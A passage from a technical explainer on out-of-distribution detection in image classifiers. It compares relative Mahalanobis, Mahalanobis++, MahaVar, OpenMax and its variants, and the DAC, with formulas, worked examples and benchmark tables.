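$$\text{RMD}_k(x) = \big(f-\mu_k\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f-\mu_k\big) - \big(f-\mu_0\big)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}\big(f-\mu_0\big)$$

The score is minus the smallest RMD_k. Up to a factor and a constant, it is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the image fits its best class with how well it fits the training data as a whole. A direction in which all classes have the same mean adds almost the same amount to both distances, so its contributions largely cancel.

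In the example with class means at (0, 0) and (12, 0), the overall mean is (6, 0). The overall variance in the first direction is 40, with 4 from within the classes and 36 from between them. In the second direction, it stays at 0.25.

| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to overall Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1), halfway between the classes | 13 | 4 | 9 |
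| (0, 2), unusual only in the second direction | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |

The plain distance ranks (0, 2) as more OOD than (6, 1), while the relative distance ranks (6, 1) as much more OOD. This change improves detection if the second direction is noise, but it removes useful evidence if only that direction shows that an image is unfamiliar, as the narrow directions seem to for SVHN.

Ren and colleagues found large gains for some networks and small losses for others, as the AUROCs in the table show. Two of the networks, CLIP (which learns to match pictures with captions) and a Vision Transformer (ViT), had first been trained on large general image collections.

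| Network | ID against OOD | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained only on the ID data | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Wide ResNet, trained only on the ID data | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| CLIP, no training on the ID data | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| ViT, fine-tuned on the ID data | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% |
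| ViT, fine-tuned on the ID data | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 98.8% |

They suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not help distinguish the classes, which leaves less for the subtraction to correct. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where the relative distance helped most with networks that had not been fine-tuned on that dataset. They also found that some networks needed only a few wide directions for good detection, some needed nearly all of them, and one ViT did best with mainly the narrow ones.

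The relative distance was also more stable during training. For a network that classified genomic sequences, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66% to 53% as training continued, although test accuracy rose. The relative distance's AUROC rose along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

Another repair, from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically. This raised the plain distance's average AUROC on four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%, and it also improved the relative distance.

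### Mahalanobis++

The plain distance also performs very differently across networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs screened to exclude ImageNet objects. At the threshold that kept 95% of ImageNet images, the detector wrongly accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images with a SwinV2 network, but 31.3% with a ViT that was slightly less accurate as a classifier.

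They traced the problem to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian in about a thousand dimensions, almost all of them would have nearly the same length, with a squared length close to the squared length of the class mean plus the sum of the variances. In SwinV2, lengths varied far more than this, both within and between classes. The ViT's lengths behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

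Images with short feature vectors tended to get small distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD images with short feature vectors. Müller and Hein found that lengthening the feature vectors of OOD images improved detection, while shortening them made it worse. This explains why the method often accepts completely black or single-coloured images, which activate the network only weakly and therefore have short feature vectors.

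Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}$$

The detector then computes the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances from these normalised features. Nothing else changes, and there is no parameter to tune. The spread of SwinV2's features also became more similar across classes, as the detector assumes when it uses one covariance matrix for all of them. A measure of how much class variances deviate from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 and stayed at 0.05 for the ViT.

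Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD datasets and eight CIFAR-100 classifiers on six OOD datasets. The table shows the average FPR95, with in-distribution (ID) as the positive class.

| Score | ImageNet, 44 networks | CIFAR-100, 8 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 52.7% | 62.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 44.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | – |
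| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% | – |

With normalised features, the plain distance did better on average than the relative one. Normalisation also fixed the problem with very simple images. Before it, the SwinV2 detector accepted at least 10% of the images in ten of 17 tests with synthetic images, and afterwards it did so in none.

Normalisation made detection worse for three of the 44 ImageNet networks. Two were ViTs from the same family as the well-behaved ViT, where normalisation had little to correct, and their FPR95 rose by two to three percentage points. The third was a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

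Dividing by the full length may not be the best choice for every network. Janiak and colleagues use a general version with an adjustable exponent β:

$$\phi_\beta(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert^{\beta}}$$

Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The value of β is chosen for each network using only ID data. For each candidate value, two quantities are multiplied: the number of directions in which features vary locally, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. A low product tended to go with good detection, and the β chosen this way usually did better than either fixed value.

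### MahaVar

All the scores so far use only the distance to the nearest class, apart from the relative version's comparison with the overall Gaussian. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add information from the distances to the other classes. They observed that a familiar image usually lies close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, whereas the distances of an unfamiliar image are more alike. The variance of an image's distances across the classes is therefore higher for familiar images. The score adds this variance to that of Mahalanobis++:

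$$S(x) = -\min_k d_k(x) + \alpha\,\text{Var}_k\big[d_k(x)\big]$$

where d_k(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k, computed from normalised features.

Suppose there are four classes. One image has squared distances of 10, 30, 30 and 30, and another has 10, 14, 18 and 22. The nearest distance is 10 for both, so Mahalanobis++ cannot separate them. The variances of the squared distances are 75 and 20, so with α = 0.1 the scores are −2.5 and −8, and the second image looks more OOD.

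Kim and Yoon explain the pattern through neural collapse. In a well-trained classifier, features tend to gather tightly around their class means, while the means become equally distant from one another. Kim and Yoon prove that, under idealised versions of these conditions, familiar images have a higher variance than unfamiliar ones that are sufficiently far in angle from all class means. K equally distant means need at least K − 1 dimensions, so a ViT with 768 features cannot fully reach this arrangement for ImageNet's thousand classes. The variance term raised the ViT's AUROC by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for each of two networks with more features.

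The weight α has to be tuned with OOD images. Kim and Yoon used the validation images that OpenOOD v1.5 provides, which come from the same source as one of the test datasets. This probably gives the detector a minor advantage, since Lee and Kang found no inflation when they tuned a single constant on the benchmark's validation set.

The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95, again with ID as the positive class. The CIFAR results are for a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet results are averages over three networks. Every Mahalanobis score comes from a single layer, without the input change.

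| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 89.9% / 51.3% | 78.7% / 79.9% | 80.8% / 66.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1% / 66.5% | 66.9% / 90.7% | 80.2% / 62.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8% / 49.6% | 82.8% / 70.3% | 87.8% / 47.4% |
| MahaVar | 91.1% / 45.6% | 83.8% / 68.0% | 88.6% / 44.7% |

The plain distance had a lower AUROC than maximum softmax on all three. Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement since then, and the variance term adds about a point or less. The variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.9% on ImageNet.

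In the main comparison, MahaVar had the best averages on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a score based on the nearest training images had a slightly higher AUROC than MahaVar, at 91.8%. The best detector depends on the network. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the logits, scored 90.4% and MahaVar scored 88.2%. With a Swin Transformer, SCALE scored only 63.6%, compared with 89.5% for MahaVar.

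The variance term lowered AUROC on some dataset pairs, which the averages do not show. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC fell from 90.2% to 85.2%. On the near-OOD CIFAR pairs, it stayed at 87.7% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and fell from 77.0% to 76.4% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where maximum softmax reached 78.5%.

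## How does OpenMax work?

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax as a replacement for the softmax step of a trained classifier. Like the Mahalanobis detector, OpenMax measures how far an image lies from the average of each class, but it uses logits instead of features. It then turns the distances into a logit for an "unknown" class.

OpenMax relies on the pattern of all the logits. A network trained on ImageNet gives a photograph of a hammerhead shark a high logit for "hammerhead", fairly high ones for other sharks, whales and large fish, and low ones for birds and baseballs. Bendale and Boult were especially concerned with fooling images, computer-generated patterns that people cannot recognise but that a network assigns to some class with near certainty. The process that generates them raises one class's logit without adjusting those of related classes.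 Softmax can therefore give "hammerhead" a probability close to 1 even though the logits as a whole look nothing like those of a real shark photograph.

### How far is unusually far?

OpenMax prepares a trained K-class network in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each class k, average the logit vectors of these images to get a mean μ_k.
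3. Measure the distance from μ_k to each of these logit vectors.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the η largest distances, where η is called the tail size.

In an example from the documentation for Bendale and Boult's code, the network correctly classified 1,224 of the 1,300 training images in one ImageNet class. OpenMax computes the class mean from all 1,224 but fits the Weibull distribution using only the 20 farthest from that mean.

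The fitted curve gives an outlier probability for any distance d from the class mean:

$$F_k(d) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left(\frac{d-\tau_k}{\lambda_k}\right)^{\kappa_k}\right) \quad \text{for } d > \tau_k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here τ_k sets where the curve starts, λ_k sets how far it stretches, and κ_k sets its shape. With τ = 3, λ = 2 and κ = 1.5, the outlier probability is 0 up to a distance of 3, then 0.30 at 4, 0.63 at 5 and 0.94 at 7. Each class has its own curve, so the same distance gives a lower outlier probability for a class with more varied images.

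Because the curve describes only the tail, F reaches 0.5 near the middle of the 20 largest distances. In the example class, only about ten of the 1,224 images lie beyond that point. A larger tail size includes distances closer to the mean, so OpenMax rejects more unfamiliar images but also more familiar ones.

The choice of a Weibull distribution comes from extreme-value theory, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the distribution of the largest of n randomly drawn distances, suitably shifted and rescaled, can converge to only three families of curves as n grows. For quantities with an upper limit, the typical family is the reversed Weibull, called "weibull_max" in the Python library SciPy. The logits and distances of images have an upper limit because pixel values have a fixed range.

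The theorem motivates the method but doesn't give its exact formula. A reversed Weibull ends at an upper limit, whereas F_k starts at a lower limit and approaches 1 without reaching it. The theorem also describes the maxima of separate samples, while OpenMax uses the 20 largest distances in one sample. A related theorem covers values above a high threshold and leads to the generalized Pareto family, which Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues use in a later detector, PostMax.

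### Computing the unknown class

For a new image with logits z₁, …, z_K, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top α. If class k has rank i and the image lies at distance d_k from its mean, then

$$w_k = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i + 1}{\alpha}\,F_k(d_k), \qquad \hat{z}_k = w_k z_k, \qquad \hat{z}_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_k (1-w_k)\,z_k$$

All other classes keep a weight of 1. The total amount removed from the known classes' logits becomes the logit of the unknown class, so the sum of the logits stays the same. Softmax then converts the K+1 logits into probabilities. OpenMax rejects the image if the unknown class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

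Suppose that three classes have logits 10, 4 and 1, that α = 2, and that the outlier probabilities for the top two classes are 0.8 and 0.5:

| Class | Logit | Softmax probability | Weight | New logit | OpenMax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.7% | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2% | 1 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.75 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Unknown | – | – | – | 8 + 1 = 9 | 99.6% |

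The factor (α − i + 1)/α makes lower-ranked classes count less. This matters because a familiar image is usually far from the mean of every class but its own. If the same logits came from a typical image of class 1, the outlier probabilities might be 0.02 and 1. The new logits would be 9.8, 2 and 1, and the unknown class would have a logit of 2.2 and only 0.05% of the probability.

The formula printed in the paper is different:

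$$\omega_k = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,\exp\left(-\left(\frac{d_k-\tau_k}{\lambda_k}\right)^{\kappa_k}\right)$$

The exponential is 1 − F_k, which falls with distance. As printed, the formula would therefore take the most score from images close to a class mean and none from those far away, the opposite of the intended effect. In the example, the unknown class would get only 0.03%. The printed rank factor is also zero for the last of the α classes, so that class would never change. The released code's documentation does not give the weights, but the paper's text describes them as a scaled Weibull cumulative probability, which is F. The version with F and the factor (α − i + 1)/α follows that description and revises all α classes.

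Even this version has a weakness. Because it multiplies logits by weights, adding the same constant to every logit can change the result. If every logit in the example were 11 lower, softmax probabilities and Euclidean distances would stay the same. But the top logit would be −1, multiplying it by its weight would raise it to −0.2, and the unknown class would get about 9% instead of 99.6%. Ordinary training tends to keep the average logit near zero, so the top logit is normally positive, but lower-ranked ones often are not, and OpenMax revises all ten logits in a ten-class network with α = 10.

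### What the theorem on open space risk proves

Bendale and Boult also give a theorem about open space risk, the risk of assigning a known class to inputs far from the training data. Softmax does not limit this risk, because the top class's probability keeps rising as the gap between its logit and the others grows.

In OpenMax, F increases with distance, so a class gets less support as the logits move away from its mean. By the theorem, a threshold on the unknown class's probability therefore limits the risk. The argument works only if the logits that OpenMax shrinks are positive, as the example with lower logits shows.

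The limit applies to logit space, not image space. An unfamiliar image whose logits happen to lie near a class mean is inside the accepted region, and the theorem does not restrict how many such images there are or give an error rate. In one failure that Bendale and Boult show, softmax gave 52% for "streetcar" to a subway train, which was not a known class, and OpenMax gave 64%.

### F-measure and the ImageNet test

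Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image classifier with a top-1 accuracy of about 57% on ImageNet. The test set had 80,000 images:

- 50,000 were ImageNet validation images from the 1,000 known classes.
- 15,000 were photographs from about 360 categories that an earlier edition of the ImageNet competition had included and the 2012 edition had dropped.
- 15,000 were fooling images, 15 for each known class.

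They measured performance with the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

In this version of the F-measure, a true positive (TP) is a known image that the system assigns to the correct class. A false positive (FP) is a wrong answer on a known image, and a false negative (FN) is an unknown or fooling image that the system accepts as known. Many writers would call the second kind of error a false positive, but the formula treats both alike. The formula leaves out correct rejections, so a system cannot get a high F-measure merely by rejecting many unknown images.

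For example, suppose a test has 100 known and 60 unknown images. A classifier that never rejects an image and labels 60 of the known images correctly has an F-measure of 120/(120 + 40 + 60), or 0.55. If a detector cuts the number of accepted unknown images to 20 but also rejects five images that the classifier had labelled correctly, the F-measure rises to 110/(110 + 45 + 20), or 0.63. Unlike AUROC, the F-measure depends on the accuracy of the labels, the choice of threshold and the ratio of known to unknown images. If the test had twice as many unknown images and the detector accepted the same share of them, the detector's F-measure would fall to 0.56.

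OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595. It handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more (12.3%) than the network without any rejection. However, half of the images to be rejected were fooling images, designed to get high softmax confidence, so the test suited a method that uses information beyond the top class. Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax was much better at rejecting fooling images than photographs of unseen classes, many of which closely resemble a known class.

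The best settings were a tail size of 20 and α = 10. With a larger tail size, the extra rejections of familiar images outweighed the benefit, and raising α to revise more than ten classes made almost no difference. The paper says the tuning used held-out data, though its supplement also justifies the tail size with results on validation, open-set and fooling images.

### A computed class and a trained class

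OpenMax and the DAC both apply softmax to K+1 logits. The DAC computes the extra logit with separate weights, which the network learns from training outliers. OpenMax instead sums the amounts it subtracts from the other logits, so it needs no extra weights or training outliers and can be added to a classifier that is already trained. Outliers can still be used for tuning, as Bendale and Boult suggest choosing the tail size, α and the rejection threshold with training images and a sample of open-set images.

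OpenMax therefore cannot overfit to a particular collection of outliers as a trained class can, except through these few settings. It also does not require all outliers to share one convex region of feature space, since an image can be far from the class means in any direction. But it cannot change what the network has learned, so if an unfamiliar image produces the same logits as a familiar one, OpenMax gives both the same score.

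Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, combined OpenMax with training on outliers. They trained ResNet-50 networks on three selections of ImageNet classes in three ways: on known classes alone, with outliers in an extra class, and with uniform targets for outliers. They applied OpenMax and four other scoring methods to each network. Training with uniform targets improved almost all the scores, and OpenMax was one of the two methods that benefited most. Most combinations worked well on outlier classes that had appeared in training but tended to do poorly on new ones, so adding OpenMax did not remove the dependence on the training outliers.

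Implementations of OpenMax vary, which complicates comparisons between papers. Bisgin and colleagues measure cosine distances between features instead of logits, and multiply them by an adjustable factor. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*, from the PyTorch-OOD library of detectors, uses logits and a default tail size of 25. It takes the output of the unknown class as the outlier score and omits the original method's second test, which checks for low confidence in the known classes.

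### G-OpenMax

*Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) had already combined a trained extra class with OpenMax, using generated outliers. G-OpenMax trains a generative adversarial network to draw images of each known class, then uses it to generate mixtures of several classes. It keeps a mixture only if an ordinary classifier fails to identify the class that contributes most to it. A new classifier is trained with these images as class K+1, and OpenMax then recalibrates all K+1 logits.

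Ge and colleagues tested G-OpenMax on handwritten digits, with six known and four unknown classes, and on handwritten symbols, with 60 known and 35 unknown. At the best threshold, it recognised nearly ten percentage points more of the unknown images than OpenMax. In one comparison on digits, the generated class without any recalibration was about as good as OpenMax. The generator had an advantage on digits because, after training on 2 to 7, it produced shapes that looked like 8 and 9.

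On ImageNet, G-OpenMax brought no obvious improvement. The images it generated by mixing natural classes had unrealistic colours and structure, or showed only one class. On CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four unknown ones, G-OpenMax has a published AUROC of 67.5%, while the maximum-softmax baseline reached 67.7% in the test by Neal and colleagues.

### MetaMax

*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) removes the class means and distances from OpenMax. For each class, it collects the logits that the class's training images produce for all the other classes, and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest of them. With K classes, each image supplies K − 1 logits instead of a single distance. At test time, MetaMax keeps the highest logit unchanged, revises the next few and adds the amount removed to the unknown class's logit.

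They used random splits with six known and four unknown classes for the first three datasets, and 20 known classes out of 200 for Tiny ImageNet. The table shows F-measures for a DenseNet, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Softmax | OpenMax | MetaMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.813 |
| SVHN | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.547 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.512 | 0.627 | 0.683 |

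The ranking was the same with two other networks. MetaMax was also easy to tune on CIFAR-10, where the F-measure varied by less than 0.001 as the number of largest logits used to fit the curve ranged from 2 to 30.

Lyu and colleagues also report an AUROC of 93.8% on CIFAR-10, far above the 67.5% they list for G-OpenMax. This comparison is less reliable because they draw a separate ROC curve for every class, including "unknown", so their AUROC may not measure only the separation of ID from OOD images. Their AUROC table also leaves out OpenMax itself.

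Because MetaMax never lowers the highest logit, it cannot reject some images that OpenMax would. With logits of 10, 4 and 1, the unknown class could receive a logit of at most 5, so the image would still be assigned to class 1. MetaMax can reject an image only when the other logits add up to more than the highest, so it is poorly suited to the confident mistakes that OpenMax was meant to catch.

### OpenMax on plankton in 2025

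Researchers still compare other methods with OpenMax. Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, applied it to microscope images from the Baltic Sea, where cameras also record bubbles and species missing from the training set. They compared it with two methods that change how the network is trained. ArcFace separates classes by the angles between their features, and class anchor clustering (CAC) trains the network to gather each class around a fixed point.

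The zooplankton test had 12 known classes and the phytoplankton test had 40. OpenMax used a tail size of 20 and α = 5. The results below are for a ResNet-18 with one threshold for all classes. The researchers tuned this threshold on validation images of both known and unknown classes. "Known" is the share of known images labelled correctly, and "unknown" is the share of unknown images rejected.

| Method | Zooplankton, known | Zooplankton, unknown | Zooplankton, F-measure | Phytoplankton, known | Phytoplankton, unknown | Phytoplankton, F-measure |
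|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 94.6% | 64.8% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 71.6% | 92.6% |
| ArcFace | 93.8% | 72.4% | 94.2% | 93.2% | 73.7% | 93.4% |
| CAC | 96.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 72.9% | 93.9% |

OpenMax came last on F-measure in both tests, though only by one to three points. The F-measures also make detection look better than it was, because most of the test images belonged to known classes. On zooplankton, OpenMax scored 93.3% while accepting more than a third of the unknown images. The share of unknown zooplankton it rejected had a standard deviation of 19 points across the five choices of unknown classes, so the gaps between methods are small compared with the effect of which species are unknown.

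The gap widened when each class had its own threshold, with ArcFace rejecting 80% of unknown phytoplankton and OpenMax 67%. ArcFace's F-measure was still only about 1.5 points higher.

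## What did the direct comparison on CIFAR find, and was it fair?

Thulasidasan and colleagues compared the DAC with the Mahalanobis detector and OpenMax on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the DAC had the highest AUROC in every test. They ran OpenMax themselves, so that comparison is mostly fair, although only the DAC had trained on outliers. The comparison with the Mahalanobis detector is less reliable because its figures come from another paper, where FPR95 was defined differently, the detector was tuned in an unfavourable way, and the test images may have been different.

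### The main results

All three detectors used a ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained the DAC with 100,000 pictures from Tiny Images as outliers and averaged its results over five runs. They rewrote Bendale and Boult's OpenMax code in PyTorch and copied the Mahalanobis figures from Lee and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent.

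| Known classes | OOD images | DAC | Mahalanobis | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.49 / 1.89 | 95.5 / 24.2 | 90.72 / 23.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 99.88 / 0.36 | 99.0 / 4.5 | 93.39 / 24.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.91 / 0.30 | 99.5 / 1.9 | 92.16 / 18.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 86.85 / 41.31 | 84.4 / 58.1 | 80.88 / 53.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 97.14 / 12.10 | 87.9 / 29.7 | 81.22 / 32.67 |
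| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 98.45 / 7.14 | 82.3 / 43.4 | 83.08 / 30.21 |

With CIFAR-100, the DAC beat the Mahalanobis detector by 16 points on LSUN and 9 on Tiny ImageNet, but by only 2.5 on SVHN. The SVHN result is also the least certain. The DAC's AUROC there had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its mean is roughly 84% to 90%, which includes the Mahalanobis detector's 84.4%. The DAC's lead over OpenMax on SVHN is more certain because it is larger and OpenMax varied by only 1.1 points.

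Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested the DAC and OpenMax on Places365 and Gaussian noise. With CIFAR-10, the DAC had an AUROC of 99.7% on Places365 and almost 100% on Gaussian noise, against 90.7% and 84.7% for OpenMax. With CIFAR-100, the DAC had 92.7% and 99.5%, against 81.1% and 89.4% for OpenMax.

OpenMax did no better overall than the simplest detector, the maximum-softmax baseline. In a separate experiment with the same kind of network, the baseline had a higher AUROC than OpenMax on five of the ten pairs of datasets. For CIFAR-100 against LSUN, the baseline reached 87.9% and OpenMax 83.1%. Thulasidasan and colleagues do not state OpenMax's tail size or how many classes it revised, so it is hard to tell whether other settings would have helped.

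### Results against other detectors

OE is the only other method in the comparison that trains on outside images. For this test, Thulasidasan and colleagues switched to a Wide ResNet, the network Hendrycks and colleagues had used, and copied the OE results from the Hendrycks paper. The table shows AUROC in percent, with the DAC's standard deviation where it exceeds one point.

| OOD images | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, DAC | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, DAC |
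|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.4 | 99.5 | 86.9 | 85.4 ± 6.3 |
| LSUN | 97.6 | 99.96 | 83.4 | 97.7 ± 1.4 |
| Places365 | 96.2 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 94.0 ± 1.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 99.6 | 99.9 | 95.7 | 90.0 ± 11.8 |

The DAC did far better than OE on scenes with CIFAR-100, but its average was lower than OE's on house numbers and noise. Thulasidasan and colleagues count a method as tied with the DAC if its result is within one standard deviation of the DAC's. This rule favours erratic detectors, because a larger spread means more losses count as ties. On noise, OE's lead of almost six points counts as a tie.

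Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both kinds of model under the same conditions and found their average performance much closer. Part of the DAC's lead on scenes may therefore come from differences in training between the two papers.

Thulasidasan and colleagues used a larger Wide ResNet to compare the DAC with ODIN and with an ensemble of leave-out classifiers. Each classifier in the ensemble is trained with a random part of the training data held out as OOD, so the method needs no outside images. The figures are again AUROCs in percent, and those for ODIN and the ensemble come from their original papers.

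| Known classes | OOD images | ODIN | Leave-out ensemble | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 92.1 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.4 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 84.0 | 95.2 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 98.5 | 93.0 | 99.7 |

The DAC clearly beat ODIN on photographs. The leave-out ensemble matched the DAC on Tiny ImageNet and came close on LSUN, but it required training and running several networks.

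The last group of experiments compared the DAC with seven methods that estimate a network's uncertainty without training on outliers. These included deep ensembles, which combine five networks trained from different random starting points, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The DAC's AUROC was 3 to 4 points higher than the best of the seven in each CIFAR-10 test and 5 to 10 points higher in each CIFAR-100 test. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, for example, the DAC had 87.7% and the deep ensemble came second with 82.4%. The FPR95 figures for CIFAR-100 are less reliable, because the columns for mixup and temperature scaling are identical to those for two softmax baselines, apparently by mistake.

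Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge that the DAC had a significant advantage because it was the only method in this last group with additional training data.

The DAC had mixed results on text. With Wikipedia text as training outliers, it beat OE on all five OOD sets for a classifier of newsgroup posts. For a classifier of sentences from film reviews, the DAC had a higher AUROC than OE on longer film reviews (99.4% vs. 85.9%) but a lower one on descriptions of pictures (70.7% vs. 88.3%). An extra class can therefore do much worse than OE's uniform targets on some OOD inputs.

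### The separability figure

Thulasidasan and colleagues illustrate the DAC's advantage with two pairs of histograms. The scores of ID and OOD images overlap heavily for an ordinary network (left panel) but hardly at all for the DAC (right panel).

The left panel plots the winning logit, the largest logit of any known class, while the right panel plots the abstention logit, which belongs to the extra class. Training pushes the abstention logit up on outliers and down on familiar images, whereas ordinary training does nothing to make the winning logit differ between the two groups. The figure therefore mixes the effect of training on outliers with the effect of using a different score.

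Both panels show logits, but the DAC and the maximum-softmax baseline threshold probabilities, which can rank images differently. A like-for-like figure would show the largest known-class probability from both networks, or each detector's actual score.

The figure probably does not show a CIFAR classifier either. Thulasidasan's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning with Abstention* (2020), has a figure with the same title and explanation. Its legend lists Tiny ImageNet as the in-distribution data and ImageNet as the out-of-distribution data.

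In the thesis, Thulasidasan trained a network on 100 of the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes, with 100,000 unlabelled pictures from STL-10 as outliers. On ten other ImageNet classes, the DAC had an AUROC of 99.3%, compared with 73.2% for the maximum-softmax baseline. He thought the DAC's result was near-perfect probably because the test images resembled the STL-10 outliers.

A harder test in the thesis used the remaining 100 classes of Tiny ImageNet as OOD data. On this test, the DAC's AUROC was 73.4%, no better than the baseline's 73.7%, and mixup reached 76.4% without training on any outliers. The 2021 paper leaves this test out. It also never tests a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 or the reverse, the pairings that later benchmarks use as near-OOD tests.

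### How Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues tuned the full Mahalanobis detector either on images from the OOD dataset used in the test or on adversarial images. They made the adversarial images from ID images with the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, y)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss on the correct label y, so every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that increases this loss. These changes reduced the ResNet's accuracy from 94% to 24% on CIFAR-10 and from 78% to 12% on CIFAR-100. A logistic regression trained to distinguish the changed images from clean ones then provided the detector's layer weights.

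Thulasidasan and colleagues copied the results tuned on adversarial images. The table compares these with the results tuned on OOD images and with those for a DenseNet, another network that Lee and colleagues tested. All values are AUROCs in percent.

| Known classes | OOD images | DAC, ResNet | Mahalanobis, ResNet, adversarial tuning | Mahalanobis, ResNet, OOD tuning | Mahalanobis, DenseNet, adversarial tuning |
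|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.49 | 95.5 | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 99.88 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.91 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 86.85 | 84.4 | 98.4 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 97.14 | 87.9 | 98.2 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 98.45 | 82.3 | 98.2 | 97.9 |

The DAC leads in every comparison on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector leads by almost 12 points on SVHN and one point on Tiny ImageNet when tuned on OOD images, while the DAC still leads by about 0.3 points on LSUN.

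There are good reasons to leave out the results tuned on OOD images. Tuning this way requires a thousand examples of the very images that the detector is supposed to recognise as unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector separately for each test, so it had different settings for house numbers and for scenes, whereas a detector in use has a single group of settings for every image it receives. Lee and Kang found that scores fitted in this way can also depend heavily on the particular dataset.

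Adversarial tuning avoids this problem but is a poor substitute for the 100,000 varied Tiny Images photographs that the DAC learned from. It tunes the Mahalanobis detector on distorted CIFAR pictures, which look nothing like house numbers or classrooms. A fairer test would tune the detector's few settings on a sample of the same Tiny Images outliers, which would be available before deployment and would not reveal the test datasets.

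The DenseNet results show that the choice of network also matters. With adversarial tuning and no OOD images, the Mahalanobis detector on a DenseNet came within 0.6 points of the DAC on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN with CIFAR-100, and it was five points ahead on SVHN. Its large deficits on CIFAR-100 are therefore specific to the ResNet. Thulasidasan and colleagues did not test the DAC on a DenseNet, so it is unclear how much the DAC would have gained from the same change.

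### Giving the Mahalanobis detector outliers too

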